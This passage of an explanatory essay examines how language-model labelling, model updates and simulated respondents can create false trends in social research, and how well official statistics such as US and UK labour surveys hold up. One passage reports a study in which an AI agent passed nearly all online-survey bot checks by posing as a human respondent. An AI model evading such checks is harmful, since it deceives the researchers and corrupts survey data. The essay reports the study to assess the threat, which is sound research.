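*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) used this method on about 63,000 passages that mention migrants, from 1867 to 2025. The models labelled each passage as expressing solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, both or neither. The results showed fairly high solidarity after the Second World War and a marked rise in anti-solidarity since 2015. People labelled only 2,184 passages.

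Some tasks suit the method very well. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used a model to classify uses of the English verb "consider". The model made 14 errors in 1,454 examples, and these were scattered over ten decades between the 1820s and the 2010s, so they could hardly create a false trend. But it is much harder to judge whether a speech expresses solidarity than to classify how a sentence uses a verb.

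### What happens when the model changes

Companies can withdraw a model or change it without changing its name. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that other researchers may then be unable to repeat a published measurement.

A successor model has usually also learned from newer text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the text in large training collections changes from year to year. By one measure, the change is about as large as the difference between two separate collections. A model trained on recent writing could therefore apply recent ideas of what counts as rude or prejudiced, and its successor could apply slightly different ones.

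*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that models change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed a test without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

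The paper's first version tested the models only on primes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added composite numbers and found that GPT-4 was mostly guessing. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so a change in its usual answer had looked like a collapse in ability. The revised paper included composites and still found a fall in accuracy. But many of its composites were easy to spot because they were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors.

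The programming result also depended on the scoring. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail the test. Once Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed such marks, the success rate was 70% in June, up from 52% in March.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but saw no evidence of lost capability. A change in behaviour alone can distort measurements, because a model that switches from "prime" to "composite" when unsure could also switch from "rude" to "polite". But according to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers to fixed questions daily and monthly, found mostly small shifts.

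### A false trend, worked through

Suppose 20% of parliamentary speeches contain a personal insult, and this share never changes. Model A flags 90% of the speeches with insults (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the rest unflagged (its specificity). Out of 1,000 speeches, it flags 180 of the 200 that contain insults and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, so the measured share is 22%.

Model A's successor detects 80% of the speeches with insults and correctly labels 97% of the rest as free of them. It flags 160 speeches correctly and 24 wrongly, which gives a measured rate of 18.4%. Anyone who used Model A one year and its successor the next would conclude that the share of speeches with insults had fallen by about a sixth. An accuracy test would do little to reveal the problem, because Model A labels 94.0% of all speeches correctly and its successor 93.6%.

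Switching models can also hide a real change. If the true share had risen to 24.7%, the successor's estimate would have been 22%, the same as Model A's the year before.

Researchers who know a model's error rates can undo the distortion with the same correction that applies to detectors of machine-written text. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, the true share is

*p* = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

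This gives 20% for both models. For Model A, (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17/0.85 = 0.20, and for its successor, (0.184 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.154/0.77 = 0.20.

The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and comes from medical testing. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. The range is wide partly because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 uninfected people.

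Language models raise the same difficulty. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case in which specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected percentages were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero.

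### When the choice of model decides the finding

Researchers have rerun published studies with language models in place of the human labellers. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) revisited a trial of a reading programme in American primary schools. Human graders' scores had shown that the programme improved pupils' essays by 0.44 standard deviations. When eight language models graded the essays instead, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The paper also revisited a study of Russian state television, which had found that news reports tended to credit officials with good economic news. Some models' labels reproduced this result, while others' suggested that the reports blamed officials for bad news.

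Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a similar reversal in 2026 with newer models, including versions of GPT-5.5. Human labelers rated Republican legislators' tweets as slightly less uncivil than Democrats'. All ten combinations of chatbot-style model and prompt gave the opposite result, and eight of the ten differences were statistically significant. In another dataset, which tracked how often articles conveyed a political threat, some models overstated the change over the years and one understated it.

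Even a highly accurate labeller can bias an estimate if its errors follow a pattern. In a simulation by Yang and Wang, the true effect of a drug on side effects was 1.0. A labeller that was right 85% of the time and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were right about 94% of the time, but made most of their errors in one patient group, were further off, with estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. A study of social change would compare decades instead of patient groups, so the same bias could arise if a model made most of its errors in one decade.

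In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models about half the time. Most of these wrong conclusions missed a real effect. But someone who wanted a significant result could usually get one, because at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

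Prompt wording matters too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning moved results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Both findings can be right, because the 28-point shift comes from a single task and the 1% is an average over many. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes asking for the same labels in several wordings and measuring how often the answers agree.

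Some of this disagreement is not due to model error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models. Recent models agreed with human labellers about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most about texts that also divided the humans. These results are a reason not to assume that the human label is always right. But they don't rule out false trends, because a model can agree with people on most texts and still err in one direction on the rest.

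### One model, but older and older texts

Using the same model throughout solves only part of the problem, since its errors may depend on the age of the text. In the German study, the best models matched human labellers fairly well overall but too often labelled passages as expressing neither solidarity nor anti-solidarity. This error was worse for debates from 1867 to 1900, when speakers often relied on legal and constitutional arguments. Modern debates use more openly confrontational language.

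Uncorrected labels would therefore make the 19th century look more neutral than it was and exaggerate any later rise in feeling for or against migrants. *Who Warmed the Archives?* found that models' interpretations of old weather descriptions similarly depended on the age of the text.

The reported rise in anti-solidarity since 2015 is less vulnerable, because it comes from comparing recent debates with one another. Kostikova and colleagues also looked for false alarms in passages labelled by people, and found that 11.3% of the models' anti-solidarity labels on passages since 2015 were clearly wrong, often because a speaker was quoting a hostile view to attack it.

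### Safeguards and what they cost

An anchor set is a fixed collection of texts with trusted labels. Researchers measure it again whenever the model changes. In the worked example, it would show that sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80% and specificity had risen from 95% to 97%, and researchers could put these new values into the formula. People have to label enough texts of each kind and keep the labels off the web so that later models don't learn them in training.

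Anchor sets also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared five factual test sets from 2017 to 2023 with current facts and gave them drift scores of 24% to 64%. The label on an old speech doesn't become outdated in the same way, but an old set contains no new slang or issues. Researchers need to keep a fixed core and add new texts in every period.

Error rates from one set of texts may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of items to correct a model's results for 65,704 pairs, explicitly assuming that the error rates were the same throughout. That assumption may be reasonable for a single batch, but it would be risky for 150 years of speeches. Edwards and colleagues advise estimating error rates separately for groups that differ, which for historical work could require new human labels for every decade.

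Researchers can also download an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published, and keep the file. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite a comparison in which a local copy of Meta's Llama varied less between runs than human crowd workers did, while commercial models varied more. Researchers who do this need computing hardware and have to forgo better models as they appear. The model's norms also stay fixed, like those of the models trained only on dated text, so in 2046 a model from 2026 may misread phrases that people by then understand.

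When researchers do want to switch to a newer model, they can have the old and new models label the same texts, much as meteorologists who replace a thermometer run both for a while. In the worked example, this would reveal the 3.6-point gap before anyone mistook it for social change. It would not show which model was closer to the truth, and researchers would have to do it before the old model became unavailable. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months.

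Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. When Kostikova and colleagues combined three models' answers by vote, the result was wrong in 1,112 cases, and in 67% of those all three models were wrong.

### A few human labels and many machine ones

Other methods correct the final estimate directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model's estimate for the whole collection, then subtracts the model's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled. Suppose a model detects insults in 18.4% of 100,000 speeches. In the sample, it detects them in 18.0% of speeches, while people find them in 19.6%. The model is 1.6 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 20%.

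Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to trends and comparisons between groups. If people had a chance π of labelling a text, its adjusted value is

machine prediction + (human label − machine prediction)/π

if they did label it, and just the machine prediction if they did not. When people label one text in ten, each correction counts ten times, because it stands for nine other texts that nobody checked. Individual values can look absurd, but their average is right. People must choose the sample at random with known chances. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that labelling only the newest or easiest texts breaks the method.

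The table shows how much these methods could help in the worked example if people label 200 random speeches from each of two years and Model A and its successor label a very large number.

| Method | Standard error, year 1 | Standard error, year 2 | Smallest significant change between the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 5.7 points |
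| Prediction-powered inference | 1.7 points | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |

The ranking is consistent with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. Even so, a real fall from 20% to 16% would go undetected more often than not. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many human labels.

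The gain can disappear when the model is poor. In the study of legislators' tweets, people labelled a tenth of the tweets. Corrected results from the best single chatbot-style model were 20% less precise than results from those human labels alone, and combining three downloadable models only matched the precision of the human labels. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods kept false discoveries down but caused researchers to miss more real effects, raising the share missed by up to 60 percentage points.

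The German study had better results. Kostikova and colleagues simulated a project in which people had labelled only a fifth of the 2,184 passages. Design-based supervised learning cut the typical error in the decade-by-decade shares from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points for the broad categories, and from 8.6 to 4.0 for the finer ones. The method is probably the best current option for tracking slow change, though it can't detect a trend smaller than the remaining uncertainty.

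### Human standards also move

All of these safeguards rely on human labels, and human standards drift as well. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera expect that someone who labeled the same texts again a year later would label some of them differently. This drift can also be systematic. In 2018 David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that people began to call some purple dots blue as they were shown fewer and fewer blue ones. Someone who reads fewer insults each year may likewise start to count milder ones, and the figures would then not show a real decline.

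Checking labellers against other labellers doesn't remove the problem, because the new labellers have standards of their own. Researchers can still detect a shift in standards if they keep the old texts, labels and instructions together. Suppose labellers found insults in 20% of speeches from 1996, and new labellers find them in 28% of speeches from 2026. The new labellers should also relabel the 1996 speeches under the original instructions. If they find insults in 28% of those too, the apparent rise comes from the labellers, but if they find 20%, the speeches have changed.

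Without the original instructions, nobody could tell whether the 1996 labellers had used a narrower definition or had been more tolerant. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement both among people and between people and models, so the instructions are part of the measurement. The words in the instructions can also change meaning, which is a reason to store worked examples with them.

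Labels that people make when a text is new are especially valuable because later readers struggle with old texts. Agreement among the German study's labellers was 0.62 on their first batch of passages and 0.47 on a second batch with more old ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No statistical correction can fix this problem. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced design-based supervised learning, acknowledges that the method can be sensitive to mistakes in the human labels.

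### Models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers survey a language model instead of people, telling it to answer as, for example, a retired teacher in Ohio. James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play many different Americans and rate 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in a large national survey, but the answers varied too little from one invented person to the next. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over three months.

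Chen, Zaharia and Zou saw even larger changes when they gave models 1,506 questions from opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March 2023 but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed. Chance explains only a small part of that difference, because 2.8% of answers changed when the researchers ran GPT-3.5's March version twice, and 7.0% changed when they ran its June version twice. They did not ask the models to play particular people, and doing so might have made the answers steadier.

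A simulated panel also cannot reflect changes in opinion that occurred after its model's training text was written, unless someone supplies newer information. When a new model gives different answers, the cause may be newer text, the developer's tuning or a real shift in opinion, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

Simulated people may also change too little. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared the writing of 412 people over time with imitations by language models. The models varied their vocabulary more than the people did, but the meaning of their texts changed much less over time. If simulated respondents behave the same way, they would understate changes in outlook, though the study did not test survey answers.

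Simulated respondents may be useful for testing a questionnaire. But they are a poor way to find out whether public opinion has changed, since researchers would need a real survey to check their answers.

### AI answers in online surveys

Real surveys can contain simulated respondents without the researchers' knowledge. Many online surveys pay participants, which gives people a reason to have an AI agent answer for them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built such an agent and tested it on common quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

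That result demonstrates an agent's abilities but doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. Other tests suggest that survey companies can catch agents with other methods. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the survey platform Prolific tested its own detector on 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people, and that it classified every one correctly. The study's lead author works for Prolific. An opinion article in the trade publication Research Live argues that Westwood's agent faced only basic checks, and that tests of a respondent's device, network and physical behaviour are close to 100% effective.

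Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstated the threat. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* describes tests on seven platforms. The results varied widely, so researchers can't assume that one platform's record applies to another.

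A detector with a perfect score on 124 people could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. At that rate, if 1% of a survey's answers came from AI and the detector caught them all, about 70% of the answers it removed would have come from people. Removing those people's answers could bias the survey if the detector flagged some kinds of people, such as unusually fast typists, more than others.

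*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an investigation by Litman, a researcher at the survey company CloudResearch. He found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who had poor English and wanted the payment. Checks for machine-generated answers would not remove them.

A small share of false respondents matters most when it grows. Suppose 40% of people support a policy and their views never change, while AI agents support it 80% of the time. If agents grow from none of the respondents to 5%, measured support rises to 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 80% = 42%. If they grow to 15%, it reaches 46%. A pollster who asked the same question every year would see support rise steadily, although nobody had changed their mind. False respondents who answer for pay have less opportunity to enter surveys that choose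 people from a list of addresses, as many government household surveys do.

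## Whether official statistics and institutional records are insulated

Government statistics offices usually choose whom to survey, and many were collecting figures long before chatbots existed. If AI answers shifted everyone's idea of a normal unemployment rate, a 70-year-old series would still contain the old values. That makes official statistics a promising check on the shift some writers fear. But a series can become less reliable, and even a sound one is of little use to people who learn about it from an AI system that misquotes it.

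### How an office protects a long series

The American jobs report shows the main safeguards. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes an unemployment rate from a survey of households and a count of jobs from a survey of employers. The unemployment series goes back to 1948, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

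A written definition keeps the meaning of the unemployment rate steady. Apart from workers on temporary layoff, people count as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one and have looked for one in the past four weeks. Critics object that this omits people who have given up looking, but the definition does not change when the public gets used to a bad job market.

The Current Population Survey uses random sampling, so it doesn't reflect only people who are keen to take part. Interviewers approach about 60,000 households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). Before introducing a new questionnaire in 1994, the bureau ran it alongside the old one for 18 months, which helped users tell a change in the questions from a change in the economy.

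Published revisions show how an estimate developed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that employers had added 187,000 jobs in July 2023. As late replies arrived, it changed the figure to 157,000 and then 236,000. It later used state unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs, to lower the figure to 184,000 and finally 148,000. Revising the figure let the bureau take account of better evidence, though the repeated changes can look like incompetence.

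A data vintage is a series kept as an office published it on a given date. In January 2009 the US government estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It later put the fall at more than 8%. Someone with only today's series could not tell how mild the recession looked to officials at the time. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis store old vintages, so a government that secretly rewrote an old figure would have to explain why it differed from their copies.

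The independence of statistical agencies is meant to keep politicians from influencing the numbers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) belongs to the Labor Department but works without its direction, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The commissioner serves a four-year term, has no role in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). Britain also has a separate regulator that can publicly downgrade weak statistics.

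### A slow decline that people noticed

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income that production generates. This put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Nobody could have noticed the fall in workers' share of national income from daily life, because a payslip does not show it. The change was also slow, averaging about 0.4 percentage points a year on a separate BLS measure of the labour share. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reported that this measure fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level since the series began in 1947. People could see the decline because the government had kept measuring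 the same thing and journalists reported the results. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* also described workers' share as the lowest in almost 80 years.

This supports the sceptics, at least for things an office has measured for decades. But it is only one case, and a favourable one, because a record low or a fall below a round number such as 50% makes an easy headline. A slow fall that sets no record and crosses no round number may get less attention. The 49.6% is also an early estimate, and an upward revision of half a point would take it back above 50%.

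The example also shows how easily people misuse good statistics. Comparing the 63.9% from 2000 with the 49.6% from 2026 gives a fall of 14.3 points, but the figures come from different series. Within the BLS series the fall is 11.1 points. Even that comparison mixes data releases, because Crosby took the figure for 2000 from a page that BLS published in 2017. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) used gross domestic product in its headline instead of gross domestic income. The two should be equal in theory, but the government estimates them from different sources.

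### Fewer people answer

Both countries' labour market surveys have suffered from falling response, although the British one has partly recovered:

| Survey | Earlier response rate | Recent response rate |
|---|---|---|
| US households | 87% (2015) | 69% (2025) |
| US employers | 62% (2015) | 42% (2025) |
| UK households | 12.7% (July–September 2023) | 25.5% (January–March 2026) |

The response rate for the American household survey fell by about 1.1 points a year between 2013 and February 2020, when it was 82%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026). At that pace it would have been about 75% in November 2025, but it was 64%, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. A government shutdown had just ended. Nobody collected the October household data during the shutdown, so the series that began in 1948 now has a missing month.

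A low response rate does not by itself make a figure wrong. If a share *r* of the sample responds, the error from missing people is

(1 − *r*) × (respondents' rate − non-respondents' rate).

Suppose unemployment is always one percentage point higher among people who don't respond to the survey than among those who do. The survey will understate unemployment by 0.13 points when 87% respond and by 0.31 points when 69% do. As the response rate fell from 87% to 69%, the published unemployment rate would fall by 0.18 points even if true unemployment never changed. Statisticians reduce this error by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Studies reviewed by GAO found little bias in the American unemployment rate, but none of them examined the years after 2021.

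Falling response rates also make the figures less precise. In April 2025, BLS raised the smallest monthly change in unemployment that the survey must be able to detect from 0.2 percentage points to 0.3. At current sample sizes, a net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the headline rate by 0.1 points. This imprecision matters to traders who react to each month's figure, but much less for detecting slow decline, because random errors, unlike a growing bias, largely cancel over several years.

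In Britain, the problems were severe enough that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended its survey-based labour market publications from October 2023 to February 2024. The Office for Statistics Regulation removed the figures' accredited status, according to its *State of the UK Statistical System 2026* (2026). ONS then recruited more interviewers, raised payments to participants and enlarged the sample. By early 2026, its employment estimates were about as precise as before the pandemic, but its unemployment estimates were not.

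Some of the recovery in the British dataset comes from filling in missing answers. If a household misses an interview, ONS can reuse its answers from three months earlier. According to ONS figures, it did this for 4,404 of 35,871 households (12%) in early 2026. The method makes the present look slightly too much like the recent past. But if 12% of the answers are three months old, a steady trend appears only about 11 days late.

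In May 2026 a staffing error left the survey with too few telephone interviewers, so ONS had to reuse more answers. It disclosed the mistake and simulated its effect 10,000 times for each of three earlier periods. In the simulations, the employment and unemployment rates rarely moved by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Statistical agencies in both countries are short of money. BLS wants to let American households respond online, but says people may answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer. Its plan, which includes another 18-month side-by-side test, would cost about $60 million a year, and officials told GAO that a lack of funding could delay full implementation. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* quotes the economist Heidi Shierholz, who said that cuts had "knee-capped" the bureau. Smaller samples have led BLS to drop some detailed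 series, such as employment in breakfast cereal manufacturing. In Britain, ONS stopped publishing statistics on deaths in the care sector, partly because it lacked the capacity to improve them. When an agency stops publishing a series, it becomes much harder to prove a later decline in what the series measured.

### Firings and deletions

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring and cut its estimates for the two previous months by 258,000 jobs. President Trump called the numbers "rigged" and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the firing "groundless", according to Fortune (2025).

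Trump first chose E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to replace McEntarfer. The White House withdrew that nomination in September 2025 after sharp criticism of Antoni's qualifications, Newsday reports. The Senate voted 51 to 47 on August 7, 2026, to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at BLS since 2015, according to Mutikani (2026). By then, the bureau had gone a year without a confirmed head.

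There is no evidence that anyone has altered the job figures. Shierholz expects that whistleblowers would expose any meddling and thinks the loss of trust and resources could do more harm in the long run. State insurance records provide another check. In February 2026, BLS used them to cut its estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 0.5%, but the revision is weak evidence about political pressure because most of the period it covered fell before Trump took office.

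Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index in 2007 and understated inflation for years. Shoppers and private economists noticed because they could check prices themselves. A false figure for something people cannot observe, such as the share of national income paid to workers, might last longer.

Officials can also remove records. In January 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down health datasets and web pages to comply with President Trump's order on "gender ideology". The next month, a federal judge ordered the agency to restore many of them. Harvard Law School's library copied more than 311,000 datasets listed on the government's data portal.

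Undisclosed edits to official data are hard to spot. Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim reported in *The Lancet* in July 2025 that officials had substantially altered 114 of the 232 federal health datasets they examined, mostly by replacing the word "gender" with "sex". Officials disclosed the change in only 15 of the 114. The new label can misstate what a survey asked, and researchers need an older copy of the dataset to check the original wording.

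Saving a copy of a discontinued dataset preserves the old figures, but someone still has to produce new ones. After the government stopped updating its database of billion-dollar weather disasters in 2025, the nonprofit Climate Central hired the scientist who had run it and continued the work. The Agriculture Department decided the same year to end its annual report on hunger, which would be much harder for an outside group to continue because it relies on a large government survey.

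AI played no known part in these firings and deletions, and they need different remedies from AI errors. Copies outside the government's control protect against an official who deletes a table, but they don't help someone whose chatbot misreads it. Both problems can occur together if a chatbot finds an edited page and repeats the new label as if it had always been there.

### AI inside the statistics office

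Statistics offices have long used software to sort answers into categories. For example, when someone describes their job as "looking after old people in a home", the office has to assign an occupation code. American statisticians have used computers to help select the underlying cause of death since 1968. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began using machine learning to code reports of workplace injuries in 2014, and by 2019 it assigned more than 85% of the codes automatically.

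Statistical offices have made less use of generative AI. In reply to a 2025 information request, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) said it was not using generative AI in live statistical production. In June 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that British statistical offices were mostly using AI for research, testing and administrative support, but said nobody had a complete picture of its use. One tool, Survey Assist, helps ONS classify survey answers. The International Growth Centre describes similar work in Zambia, where people would still check the model's classifications.

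Automated coding could hide change if a program learns only from past coding decisions. If 1% of workers took up a new occupation and the program filed four-fifths of them under an older one, the statistical office would report a share of 0.2%. Human coders can make the same mistake, and changing the rules can have a larger effect than changing the software. When the United States adopted a new international classification of causes of death in 1999, the new rules assigned about 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia. Statisticians measured this difference by coding deaths from 1996 under both the old and new rules. An office can make such a comparison only if it keeps the original wording of its records.

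Using language models to invent missing survey answers would be riskier than reusing a household's last answer, which is crude but at least came from a member of the household. When Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as survey respondents, 48% of the estimated relationships between variables differed significantly from those in real answers, and a third of those pointed in the opposite direction, according to the OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026).

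### When chatbots quote the figures

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested whether ChatGPT could copy official figures correctly. Its staff asked for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using the latest edition of the fund's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026) gives the results:

| How the staff asked | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
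| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| With the publication supplied | 5 | 14% |

These percentages probably count individual figures, since 14% of five tables is less than one table. Each table should contain 56 figures. The IMF also revises past growth rates, so some wrong answers may have been correct in an earlier edition. Revisions would not explain the errors ChatGPT made when it was given the publication. Five attempts are too few, however, to show that supplying the publication made ChatGPT worse. The IMF (2025) also reported that leading models consistently failed at this kind of task.

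The fund has an interest in the result because it is developing an alternative, which *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes. But a British test also found problems. In July 2025 the Market Research Society asked several chatbots and search tools for Britain's quarterly economic growth in 1973, choosing that year because few websites would have the answer. Most gave wrong figures or refused, and only one was right the first time, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. The test asked only one question, and newer systems with better search may do well on it.

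Models recall some figures more easily than others. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, without web search. It recalled American unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many short-term swings in economic growth. Its growth figures also blended first estimates with later revisions, even when the researchers asked for only one. A blended figure for the end of 2008 could differ from both the estimate officials had at the time and the revised one economists have now.

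Smoothing over individual quarters distorts reference points less than bias in the long-run trend does. A model that smooths out a bad quarter in 1974 can still show that growth has slowed over 50 years. Crane and colleagues did find one directional error, a tendency to overstate low inflation in years before 1990. This would make past prices look less stable than they were. None of these tests measured whether chatbots generally place old official figures too close to current ones.

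The OECD warns that a chatbot can also quote the right number but drop its date, method or a note about revisions. It cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. A chatbot might quote a British employment figure from 2023 without saying that the regulator had withdrawn the figure's accreditation.

The IMF's alternative, StatGPT, uses a language model only to turn a question into a database query. The official database then supplies the number, so the model cannot make one up. But the model can still choose the wrong series. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists many sources and measures that could answer a simple request for "growth and inflation". A careless query about the labour share could return two accurate figures from series that are not comparable.

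A misquoted statistic is easier to correct than one that is false or missing in the official record. Anyone who doubts a chatbot's figure for 1973 can check the official table, and better software can correct the answer for everyone. But most people will not check a plausible number, so the public can remain mistaken for years even when the record is accurate.

### Courts, clinics and companies

Other institutions often have fewer people checking their records than a statistics office does. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and both later told a senator that their staff had used AI to help draft them. Lawyers in the cases spotted the mistakes because they had a reason to read closely, but an error that favours neither side may stay in the record.

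Medical notes get less scrutiny. In a 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts. The Associated Press reported the same year that Nabla, whose Whisper-based tool helped doctors write up consultations, deleted the recordings to protect patients' data. A doctor can still correct a note soon after the visit, but a historian reading it twenty years later would have only the transcript.

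There is little evidence about company records. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic noticed that it contained invented references. That report was public, but few outsiders see a firm's internal minutes, so similar errors there are less likely to be discovered.

### What official series leave out

Official statistics mainly cover things that governments tax, pay for or regulate. Universities and pollsters fill some of the gaps. The General Social Survey, run by researchers at the University of Chicago, depends on grants. It found that the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. This shows that fewer people say they trust others, but it cannot show whether their neighbours became less trustworthy.

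Skill in judgment is harder to track because few professions count good decisions, though medicine sometimes does. A 2025 study covered four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall, but it was visible only because the clinics recorded what doctors found and whether they had used AI. Editors or social workers could lose as much skill without any record showing it.

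No official statistical series measures the quality of public argument. Political scientists have scored parliamentary debates on whether speakers give reasons and respond to their opponents, and they could use old transcripts to extend those scores back for decades. But almost nobody transcribed the arguments people had at work or over dinner in 1995, so there is no baseline for measuring a decline in those.
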